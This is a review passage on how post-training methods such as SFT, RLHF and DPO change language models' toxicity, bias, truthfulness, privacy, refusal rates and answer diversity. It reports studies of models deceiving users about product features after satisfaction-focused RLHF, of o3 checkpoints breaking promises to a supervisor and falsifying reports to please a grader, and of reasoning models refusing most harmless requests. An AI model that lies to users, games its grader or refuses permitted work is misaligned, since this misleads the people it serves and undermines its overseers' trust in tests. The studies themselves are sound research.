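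Outsiders can't settle these doubts about GPT-4 by rerunning the tests. The GPT-4 report omits the training method and dataset construction, citing competition and safety. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) adds that GPT-4's exam scores are hard to replicate because the questions are unavailable. The researchers instead gave ChatGPT their own university's algorithms exam. It scored 20.5 points out of 40 with GPT-3.5 and 24 with GPT-4, about the average for their students. They could confirm that the newer model scored higher, but they couldn't isolate the effect of tuning because they had no untuned GPT-4 to test.

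## Outside experiments on safety and truthfulness

Outsiders, who can't rerun GPT-4's training without its preference stage, can tune a small open-weight model on public preference comparisons and test it after every step. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) did this with four models in *More RLHF, More Trust?* and found a clear improvement on only one of five tests.

Three of the models were Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and the fourth was the original Llama-7B. The researchers trained them on about 100,000 comparisons from the dataset Anthropic built for its early assistant. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answer in every pair (SFT), then ran PPO and DPO separately from that checkpoint. They tested each model before tuning, after SFT and after each preference method. The changes in the table are averages over the four models and both methods.

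| Test | Change over the whole process | Stage responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing immoral actions | 31% better | SFT, then further gains from PPO and DPO |
| Agreeing with stereotypes | up 150% | mostly SFT |
| Truthfulness | down 25% | mostly SFT |
| Leaking private information | up 12% | mostly PPO and DPO |
| Toxicity | about unchanged | slight rise in SFT, slight fall afterwards |

All of these are relative changes. For example, the models failed to recognize 56.8% of immoral actions before tuning, 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO, an average drop of about 17.5 points, or 31% of the starting rate.

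### What the scores measure

To measure toxicity, Li and colleagues gave each model about 1,200 unfinished sentences that tend to provoke offensive continuations. The model completed each sentence five times, and a commercial classifier scored every completion from 0 to 1. The researchers kept only the worst score for each sentence and averaged these over all $N$ sentences:

$$\text{expected maximum toxicity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{1\le j\le 5}\;\text{toxicity}(y_{ij}).$$

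If five completions score 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the sentence gets the highest score, 0.7, rather than the average, 0.24. That makes sense for a developer worried about one offensive answer in five. But a model whose answers vary less also tends to score lower, because five nearly identical completions offer fewer chances of a bad one. A lower score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the typical answer has improved.

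The bias score is the share of 1,152 statements to which the model answered "Yes" when asked whether it agreed. The researchers created the statements by combining 24 demographic groups with 16 stereotypes and wording each combination in three ways. The score rose from below 0.4 to above 0.8.

A model could get such a bias score just by saying "Yes" more often to everything. Li and colleagues suggest something similar, that the preference data made the models more inclined to agree with users (sycophancy). The same habit would also produce their one good result, on a moral test that asked whether each of 983 actions was against human morality. All 983 were, so "Yes" was always the right answer. A model that agreed with everything would get a perfect moral score and the worst possible bias score. We can't tell from these two tests whether the models learned some ethics and some stereotypes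 or just became more agreeable. Adding some harmless actions to the moral test would have helped.

The privacy test has a similar weakness. The user gave the model personal information, stressed that it was private, and then asked for it. A more obedient model will do worse on this test. It is also debatable how serious such a leak is, since the request comes in the same conversation as the secret. For truthfulness, the researchers used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, where agreeing with the user doesn't obviously help.

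### Where the damage came from

The SFT stage in this experiment was unusual because the models imitated whichever of two machine-written answers a crowdworker had preferred. InstructGPT had imitated example answers written by OpenAI's contractors. When a crowdworker had been trying to provoke harmful behavior, the preferred answer might only be the less bad of the two. Li and colleagues ran the toxicity classifier over their training data and found that 5.7% of the preferred answers scored above 0.5, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. This fits the toxicity results, since SFT taught the models to imitate some toxic text, and PPO and DPO then pushed them toward the less toxic answer in each pair.

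Li and colleagues also tried to trace the changes to individual training examples. They used influence functions, which estimate, without retraining the model, how its error on a test would change if one training example were given more weight. They propose using these estimates to find and remove the most damaging examples.

SFT can make a model less truthful even when its example answers are accurate. If an example states a fact that the base model never learned, imitating it trains the model to make confident claims about things it doesn't know. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested this on Qwen 3 4B. They had another model split 3,468 example answers into single claims, then asked the base model five questions about each factual claim, sampling two answers to each question. They deleted the claims that the base model could not recall consistently,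 about a fifth of them, and trained on what remained.

Becker and colleagues then asked for short biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 36.0% of the model's claims after ordinary SFT and 56.2% after SFT on the trimmed answers. But the model trained on trimmed answers declined to write 252 of the biographies, compared with four for the other model, and made about half as many correct claims in total. So some of the truthfulness that models lose in tuning probably has nothing to do with preferences.

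Preference tuning can itself cause harm if it rewards the wrong thing. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied models that earlier researchers had tuned with RLHF for immediate user satisfaction. The model played a shopping assistant for a user who wanted a product with a particular feature. The researchers controlled whether the model's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left the question open.

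When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, Llama 3 8B claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. When the information left the question open, unsupported claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers about the feature. These estimates changed much less than its claims to the user, which suggests that the model still had the information but had stopped reporting it.

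This is better evidence about the preference stage than Li and colleagues' truthfulness result because it compares the same model before and after RLHF. It is also close to a worst case, because RLHF trained the model to satisfy customers before the product arrived, when a false claim about it would still please them.

### How far the results carry over

Li and colleagues expect larger models to show the same trends, because earlier research found that larger models aren't inherently more trustworthy on the measures that got worse. For truthfulness, the developers found the opposite trend, with RLHF raising TruthfulQA scores for InstructGPT and for Anthropic's larger models. The tests aren't identical, since OpenAI graded written answers, but model size is a plausible reason for the disagreement. Li and colleagues' models also learned from judgments about a much larger model's answers, as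 Anthropic's small models did.

The choice of data further limits the conclusion. Anthropic's crowdworkers judged general helpfulness and harmlessness, but nobody labeled the answers for stereotypes, privacy or factual accuracy. When Meta used safety-specific data for Llama 2-Chat, toxic output on ToxiGen almost disappeared. Li and colleagues' experiment is therefore good evidence that tuning a model for general approval does not also improve it in these other respects, but weak evidence about what targeted preference data can do.

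The reward model matters less than one might think. This one ranked only 69% of held-out pairs correctly, but OpenAI's reward models were about as accurate at predicting the choices of contractors whose data they weren't trained on. DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model, also produced much the same results as PPO.

### Safety in newer models

Olmo 3 allows a more current test, because its developers released checkpoints from every stage. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter versions on two collections of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. Another AI model judged whether each answer gave harmful help. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for the ordinary assistant (Instruct) and the reasoning model (Think), which start from the same base model.

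| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Post-training as a whole made Olmo 3 much safer, which supports the broad form of the 2023 claim. But SFT produced nearly all of the gain, and DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches. DPO may have had this effect because Olmo 3's preference pairs treated a larger model's answer as better than a smaller one's, and so did not directly indicate which answer was safer. It is also unclear how much of the gain to credit to SFT itself, because its example answers came largely from other companies' tuned models.

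Latif and colleagues also tested versions of Olmo 3 from a separate series of reinforcement learning runs. On SORRY-Bench, the unsafe rate ranged from 10.3% for a version trained on following instructions to 55.7% for one trained on general tasks, which was higher than the base model's rate. These versions differ in their data as well as their rewards, but the range suggests that reinforcement learning has no fixed effect on safety.

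*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a pipeline in which reinforcement learning came before DPO and brought most of the safety improvement. The developers report that reinforcement learning added 12.4 points on BBQ, a test of social bias, for the 70-billion-parameter model, and 8.6 points on ToxiGen for the 8-billion-parameter model. Together with the Olmo results, these figures suggest that the content of each stage matters more than its name.

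Later training can also undo safety gains. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), Kini, Reddy and colleagues compared instruction-tuned models with reasoning models built from them, using several of the same tests as Li and colleagues. Average toxicity rose from 17.7% to 41.9% in models trained to reason through SFT, and to 31.4% in those trained through reinforcement learning. Telling the SFT models to avoid toxic language barely helped. When the prompt included examples of protecting personal information, the instruction-tuned models still leaked it 22% of the time and the SFT reasoning models 83%. A safety result for an assistant may therefore not hold for a reasoning model built from it, although the added training was not preference tuning.

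Latif and colleagues found that switching on Qwen3's reasoning mode, even without further training, raised the rate of unsafe responses at all four model sizes they tested, though the increase was not statistically significant for the largest. Determined users can also get around trained refusals, and customers' own fine-tuning can weaken them.

### Refusing harmless requests

Kini and colleagues found an extreme case of over-refusal when they asked models to judge whether the behavior in short scenarios was wrong. The instruction-tuned models refused to answer 0.5% of the time, while the SFT reasoning models refused 82.7% of the time. The SFT reasoning models also refused about three-quarters of questions about current events, including events from before their training data ended. These same models had become more toxic and more prone to leaking information, so a high refusal rate does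 not show that a model is safe.

That over-refusal came from training for reasoning, but safety training can also cause it. Latif and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on Llama models in which adding safety examples to fine-tuning made the models safer but also made them refuse harmless requests excessively. Meta had seen the same trade-off in Llama 2.

Some refusals of harmless questions are desirable. When Becker and colleagues' model declined to write a person's biography, the ordinary SFT model had nearly always made things up about that person. On another test, however, their model declined some questions about well-known subjects. A useful over-refusal test therefore has to check both whether the request was harmless and whether the model could have answered correctly.

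### Overt and covert prejudice

Li and colleagues measured bias by asking models directly about stereotypes. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, used an indirect method. They collected tweets in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up", and paired many of them with versions in standard American English. They had 12 models predict what the writers were like, using prompts that never mentioned race.

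The 2024 preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* reports that language models associated African American English with adjectives such as "lazy", "dirty" and "rude", and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the defendant used African American English and 62.1% when the defendant used standard English.

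Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 to examine the effect of human feedback. They rated each model's top five adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named African Americans, the average rose from −0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5, and words like "brilliant" replaced words like "aggressive". When the only cue was dialect, the averages were −1.15 and −1.03, with no significant difference. Tuning widened the gap between overt and covert prejudice by reducing overt prejudice, without measurably worsening covert prejudice. The paper's statement that human feedback "exacerbates" the gap is easy to misread as saying that covert prejudice got worse.

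GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 differ in more than human feedback. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) therefore tuned Llama 3 8B themselves, using DPO and two other preference methods with Anthropic's data. None of the methods changed the overall pattern of dialect associations much, even with longer training, other preference datasets or comparisons translated into African American English. Running SFT first made the associations harder to change. The researchers updated only a small set of added parameters, and none of the original datasets targeted dialect, so better data might still work. But ordinary harmlessness data evidently does little to reduce dialect prejudice.

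The reward model may contribute to the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models often scored African American English texts lower and were on average 4% less accurate on them.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) report in *Aligned but Blind* that tuning made hidden bias worse in Llama 3 70B. When they asked whether the model agreed with negative statements linking "black" to guilt or weapons, biased answers fell from 49.6% in the base version to 8.1% in the tuned version. When they had the model pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", biased pairings rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be neutral. Sun and colleagues traced this rise to the tuned model's internal activity, which represented "black" in these prompts more as a color than as a race. They argue that this keeps the model's learned safeguards from activating.

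If the model treats "black" as a color, some of those pairings may reflect the color's gloomy associations rather than a view of Black people. When the researchers used names that suggest race, such as DeShawn and Jake, the tuned model's figure was only 38.5%. Hofmann and colleagues' dialect test doesn't have this ambiguity and remains the stronger evidence that tuning leaves covert prejudice in place.

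### Reinforcement learning and the grader

A model can also behave well in tests because it has learned what graders reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3 for this. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, so the researchers could test four checkpoints that outsiders normally can't. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run meant to improve capabilities, with no safety training, so the results concern reinforcement learning in general rather than preference tuning.

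The researchers generated two opposite versions of thousands of fictional memos, articles and guides, and trained one copy of each checkpoint on each version. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other version swapped these preferences. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might have recognized the test.

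Both copies then received the same coding task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the work only by using it. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time after training on documents that described the opposite. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on how the documents described the grader than the early checkpoint's did.

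Later checkpoints might simply absorb such documents better. To check, Højmark and colleagues ran a similar test with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and varied whose preferences conflicted. As training progressed, checkpoints increasingly followed the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership. When the conflict was between users and leadership, behavior changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on average across 14 coding tests but mixed on some of them.

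If released models behave this way, safety tests could overstate how well they act when nobody is grading them. But the released o3 went through safety training, and this study didn't measure how much that would change the result. Most of the study's tests were coding tasks, although the honesty result also held in a test where the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF may be most aware of what is rewarded in conversation, where the grader is a reward model built from human preferences.

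## Experiments on consistency and variety of answers

Safety tests usually score a model on one answer to a fixed prompt, or on the worst of a few. People who rely on an assistant also need to know whether it would have answered the same way an hour earlier, or if they had phrased the question differently. "Consistency" here covers four properties: whether a model gives the same answer when someone repeats a question; whether it gives the same answer when someone rewords it; whether it makes its mistakes where users expect them, on hard questions and not on easy ones; and whether models from different companies answer alike. Someone who uses only one model would not notice the last of these.

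*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) makes similar distinctions between consistency, robustness and predictability, and warns that more capable models aren't automatically more reliable.

Whether more consistency is better depends on the task. A user who has a model work out the same sum sixteen times wants the same answer each time, but sixteen nearly identical short stories are a fault. Whether tuning helps therefore depends on the kind of variety it removes.

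### Repeating the question

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras made the most detailed measurements in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). They tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, three successive stages from each of the Think and Instruct lines, and six "RL-Zero" models made by applying reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT or DPO. Each model answered every prompt 16 times. The prompts covered 15 tasks, including summarization, math, programming, story writing and questions about contested values.

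To compare meaning rather than wording, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two such lists $e_i$ and $e_j$ is 1 when they point in the same direction. Output diversity is then the average distance over all pairs of the $K$ answers to a prompt:

$$D=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr).$$

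Sixteen answers make 120 pairs. A score of 0 means that all 16 answers have the same meaning. The base model averaged 0.32, the finished Think model 0.12 and the finished Instruct model 0.11. The table shows how much diversity each stage added or removed, in percentage points, with the base model's diversity set at 100%.

| Model line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
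| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (average) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Preference tuning caused about a third of the total loss of variety in the Instruct line and very little of it in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the training data. The SFT examples for Think came from only two teacher models, while those for Instruct came from more sources. According to their explanation, imitating the two teachers left Think with little variety for DPO to remove.

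The Instruct line's 38-point loss should be interpreted with care, because its SFT began from the Think line's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. Training on the broader examples raised diversity from 38% of the base level to 62%, and DPO then removed much of that gain. How much variety preference tuning removes therefore seems to depend on how much is left when it starts, although the two lines differ in several ways and nobody has varied only the data.

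A reader could easily miss the loss of diversity because the wording became more varied. On story prompts, the Think model used more varied word sequences than the base model (0.80 against 0.23 on a scale of lexical variety), but its stories were less diverse in meaning (0.20 against 0.54). Turning off the model's reasoning does not restore the variety. When the researchers made the Think models answer directly, accuracy fell by as much as 32% on the hardest tasks and diversity did not change.

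### Removed errors and lost alternatives

A fall in diversity is beneficial if the answers that disappeared were wrong. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, the base model solved 56% on a single try, the Instruct model 80% and the Think model 93%. But every model solved between 94% and 97% of the problems at least once in 16 tries. On this test, post-training added hardly any new ability, but it made the model reliably solve problems it could already solve some of the time. That is a large gain for users, who normally ask once.

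To separate removed errors from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues calculated diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers: once over all 16 answers ($D_a$) and once over the correct ones only ($D_c$). The share of the loss that reflects real narrowing is

$$\frac{\text{fall in } D_c}{\text{fall in } D_a}.$$

Suppose diversity falls from 0.30 to 0.10 across all answers and from 0.20 to 0.08 across the correct ones. These are drops of 0.20 and 0.12, so 60% of the loss happened among correct answers and the other 40% came from removing mistakes.

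The share of the lost diversity that came from narrowing among correct answers varied widely. It was less than 10% on HumanEval and 38% on MBPP, both programming tests, 57% to 64% on math, and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. People who call the loss of diversity harmful and people who call it quality control are both partly right, depending on the task.

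Reducing the variety of correct answers weakens techniques that depend on it. One is majority voting, in which the model answers a question many times and the most frequent answer is chosen. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4. Some of that difference is unavoidable, since a model that is already right 93% of the time has little room to improve. But Karouzos and colleagues also compared two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. Voting raised accuracy by 15 points for the model with more varied correct answers and by 7 for the other.

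Voting made every model worse on TruthfulQA, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception that the question tends to elicit. An answer can therefore be false even if a model gives it consistently, such as 16 times out of 16.

Story and opinion prompts have no answer key, so this method can't break down the diversity lost on them. Both finished models lost 63% of the base model's diversity on story prompts, yet GPT-4.1 mini, as judge, preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the diversity but won only about half of their comparisons. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, the Think model lost 78%. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell which viewpoints disappeared, because their scores measure only how much the answers vary.

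Even so, released models don't always give the same results when rerun. *Beyond accuracy* tested 12 models three times each on an automated medical assessment task, and several that were flawless on one run failed outright on another.

### How much of the sameness comes from the base model

A base model's output may vary partly because it doesn't consistently answer the question. Fortier, Chen and West argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) that models learn to favor certain answers before any tuning, and that post-training reveals and magnifies this tendency.

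They first had Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times after each stage of post-training. Answers were already very similar after SFT, with an average cosine similarity above 0.7 for most requests, and DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly. This seems inconsistent with the 23 points that DPO removed from Olmo 3 Instruct, probably because the tasks differed. Karouzos and colleagues found DPO's largest effects in summarization and code reasoning, which have little in common with open-ended requests.

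Fortier and colleagues then tried to control what a model converges on. They fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general answers plus 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they planned to test: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. When they asked the model for 100 metaphors on each topic, four of the five topics each had one image that was clearly the most common, although the training examples contained none of those images.

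Next they added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When it used the model's most common image for that topic, the image appeared in 48% to 92% of the new answers, compared with 1% to 12% when it used the sixth most common. Deliberately odd food metaphors had no effect. For example, after training on a comparison of time to a sandwich, the model still most often compared time to a river, in 48% of its answers. It consistently used the sandwich image only when the training data contained five to seven copies of the metaphor.

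Finally, they got similar results without any training. Asked to complete "Here is a metaphor about time", the base model compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", as an assistant's reply might, the model compared time to a river 87% of the time, and the base versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief 85% and 76% of the time.

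This is good evidence that a base model can contain a narrow set of favorites that appears once it starts to write like an assistant, but weaker evidence about why answers are similar in general. The controlled experiments used one kind of request, five topics and a tiny SFT dataset, and the favorite image sometimes changed between the base model and Meta's finished model. They also changed only the SFT stage, so they don't show what preference tuning can add.

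A study of fiction found a larger role for preference tuning. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut off published stories partway and had four successive checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model continue them. For stories from *The New Yorker*, writing style varied six times as much across the base model's continuations as across the human originals. Variation fell to 0.84 times the human level after SFT and 0.49 times after DPO. The first drop is hard to interpret because the base model received only the story, while the tuned models also received an instruction to continue it. The second drop doesn't have this problem, since the SFT and DPO models both received the instruction.

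The pattern was similar for conflict. Sentences expressing it made up about 47% of the base model's text, 20% of the human text and 7.5% of the finished model's. Some of what post-training removes is therefore excess, and base models are not a natural standard of good variety. Here, though, post-training reduced conflict to well below the human level.

### Overriding the default answer

A narrow default would matter less if users could change it by asking. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether users can still do this after one-sided training.

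The questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable choices, one for each side of a cultural value such as individualism against collectivism. The researchers trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favor one side, then tested them on new questions. They used a neutral prompt to see which side each model chose by default, and a second prompt that described one of the two values and told the model to answer by it. They counted a question as steerable only if the model could follow either side when told to.

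Within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, SFT made the models choose the trained side on nearly all new questions. As training continued, they also lost the ability to follow the other side on request. RLHF on Llama and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini had the same two effects. At a fixed number of training steps, a larger $\beta$, meaning more optimization pressure, made the models harder to steer. Models stayed steerable for longer when they answered in their own words, and for a time some could still argue for a view that they no longer picked from two options.

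A model might fail because it resists the instruction or because it no longer knows which answer fits. To distinguish these cases, the researchers asked the models which of the two answers expressed a given value. The models became worse at recognizing the right answer as they became worse at following the instruction, and outright resistance explained only a small share of the failures. Brief fine-tuning on these recognition questions then raised both abilities in the Llama models from near zero to over 90%, while the trained default mostly remained. The knowledge was evidently recoverable, but the two kinds of prompt had similar wording, so part of the recovery may be transfer between nearly identical tasks.

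The experiments by Dierking and colleagues show what one-sided training can do. Each training signal favored one side, unanimously except in some RLHF runs with deliberately mixed labels. The researchers don't present the results as a description of deployed models, whose training mixes many values and aims. The results suggest that developers can give a model a firm default without giving up flexibility, provided they test for both.

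### Rewording the question

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) ran the largest comparison of how tuned and untuned models respond to reworded requests, published in *Nature* as *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule. They worded the request in 15 natural ways for each area.

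These results are more positive than the paper's title suggests. Tuned models answered correctly more often, and rewording the prompt changed their results less. Untuned GPT-3 showed some abilities only when the prompt was carefully chosen, much as OpenAI found when it gave the model worked examples. The improvement was smaller for LLaMA, and even the more consistent models were still sensitive to wording on some groups of questions.

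Other experiments give conflicting results on whether tuning helps. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) found that conventional instruction tuning, a form of SFT, often left models more sensitive to rewording than their base versions. Llama 3 8B became more sensitive with every training set in the study. That work used a general index of prompt sensitivity, while Zhou and colleagues checked whether answers stayed right or wrong. A model could do better on one measure and worse on the other.

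*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) sums up earlier research as showing that instruction tuning raises average scores but leaves sensitivity to prompt wording largely intact. One of its examples is Llama 2-Chat, the model behind the 2023 claim. In a test of the 70-billion-parameter version, the scores for the best and worst prompt wordings were more than 45 points apart, with the worst at 9.4%. The larger versions had higher average scores than the smaller ones, and their scores varied slightly more.

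Part of the disagreement comes from weak comparisons. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) points out that most studies compare different models or model families instead of measuring one model before and after a particular kind of training. The effect of SFT is therefore uncertain, and the effect of preference tuning is even more so.

Newer models still lose accuracy when small details of a request change, though the best lose much less. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that measures how consistently a model follows slight variations of an instruction. On requests that limited the number of words, GPT-5 had an ordinary accuracy of 96% and a stricter score of 88%, while Qwen3-32B had 83% and 40%.

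### Errors where users don't expect them

Zhou and colleagues' title is a warning about how errors are distributed. Nobody uses a model as a calculator if it always fails at addition, but if it adds 50-digit numbers correctly, people will trust its answer to "Add 3913 and 92" without checking, even when that answer is wrong.

The researchers asked people how hard they expected the questions to be and used their answers to place every question on a scale from 0 to 100. Models failed more often on questions that people considered hard, but almost no model had a range of easy questions on which it could be trusted completely. A rare exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. GPT-4's improvements over GPT-3.5 came mostly on questions of medium and high difficulty.

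Zhou and colleagues also sorted answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, the last meaning that the model didn't really answer. They calculated how often a failure took the form of a wrong answer:

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{avoidant}}.$$

Suppose a base model gets 40 of 100 questions right, avoids 40 and gets 20 wrong, while a tuned version gets 60 right, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. The tuned model is more accurate, but if avoided questions count as failures, the share of failures that are wrong answers has risen from 33% to 88%. The real models moved in this direction, and avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4. Human checking did not make up for this. When volunteers checked the models' output, only easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were reasonably safe from errors that the model made and the volunteer missed.

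Two details in the study weaken the case against preference tuning. The untuned models' "avoidance" was often text that nobody could read as an answer, so it was a visible failure and hardly a sign of caution. The tuned BLOOM models also shifted from avoidance to error, even though they had learned only from example tasks and not from human preferences, so teaching a model to answer at all may be enough to cause this shift.

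Outside experts raised other objections in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia doubted that many people use language models for anagrams or sums. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid noted that *Nature* published the paper more than a year after receiving it, so the models dated from 2023. When he tried some of its prompts on OpenAI's newer o1-preview, he saw a significant improvement. Zhou and colleagues replied to such doubts with a collection of dozens of failures by o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, but handpicked examples, whether successes or failures, are compatible with a much lower error rate.

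Later tests suggest that errors have become rarer but are still hard to predict. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed faulty and ambiguous questions from standard tests of simple tasks and found that almost every leading model still made mistakes on almost every test. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of graduate economics exam problems before answering them. They could identify the very hardest problems, but their ratings of the rest barely matched how well they did. Adding a red herring to a problem lowered accuracy by about 13 points on average, with the largest drops on problems the model had rated easy. Neither experiment included untuned models, so neither shows what tuning contributed to these errors.

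*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) compares base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 with 70 and 405 billion parameters. The models saw the rising phase of a simulated epidemic only as a series of numbers and had to forecast a range for later values, after a public-health measure eventually made cases fall. Both larger size and post-training made the long-range forecasts worse, mainly because the models extended the upper end of the range along the growth curve. At the longest horizon, post-training increased the error at least tenfold on 41% of the series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger. Post-training did not have this effect when growth was linear, so the problem is specific to fast growth that later reverses.

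Merrill and colleagues warn that their comparison "bundles RLHF with broader post-training", a limitation that also applies to Zhou and colleagues' pairs of LLaMA models.

### Different models, similar answers

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang, Chai and colleagues, is the best-known study of how similar the answers of different companies' models are. According to Karouzos and colleagues, it found highly uniform answers across many model families and sizes. Fortier and colleagues took their 100 open-ended requests from it, such as writing a metaphor about time. These requests have many good answers, yet models tend to give similar ones, both when one model answers repeatedly and when different models answer. This makes the requests useful for studying convergence, but results from them probably overstate how alike models are on an average request.

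For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute to write a story, giving each model five versions of the request 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. About half mentioned a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character named Elias, a name that appeared some 900 times as often as in contemporary novels. The models were small and cheap, but the researchers report that larger models in the same families write similar stories.

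The 11 words are also rare in the web text that Olmo 3 was trained on, so this habit probably doesn't come from the base model. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data contain any of them, but the share rises from 3.0% of the stories used in SFT to 8.0% of the preferred stories used in DPO and 10.9% of those used in reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that tuning steers models toward these harmless tales and away from the fan fiction and adult material that make up much of the data. They didn't retrain a model without the lighthouse stories, so the cause remains a guess, and they could inspect the training data of only one of the four developers.

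This result seems to contradict Fortier and colleagues, who found that tuning amplifies favorites but doesn't introduce them. Both could be right if the effect depends on repetition. A single sandwich metaphor had no effect, but several copies did, and the 3,053 stories provide far more repetition. Base models may supply the conventional associations, such as the one between time and rivers, while post-training adds a few peculiar ones. Developers also train on one another's outputs, as the Allen Institute did with OpenAI's models for Olmo 3 Instruct, which would help such habits spread between developers.

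*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that different model families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. Overlapping training data could explain this, but the study couldn't identify the cause. Checking one chatbot's answer with another company's chatbot is therefore less likely to catch an error than it would be if the models made mistakes independently.

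## Why optimizing for approval amplifies some behaviors

Preference tuning made InstructGPT more truthful, yet RLHF for immediate user satisfaction led Llama 3 8B to invent product features. The formula for the ideal tuned model can explain both results. Tuning makes an answer more common if it earns a higher reward than the starting model's other answers, whether or not it is good.

### Deriving the ideal tuned model

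The ideal tuned model, as noted earlier, is the starting model reweighted by reward. Shapira and colleagues prove this by checking that no other model does better on the training objective. With the rescaling written out, the formula is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO, gives

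$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}+\log Z(x)\right).$$

Now put this expression into the training objective for any model $\pi$. The starting model appears once in the reward and once in the penalty, and the two cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}})=\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z-\frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

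Training can't change the first term on the right. The second is zero if $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best solution.

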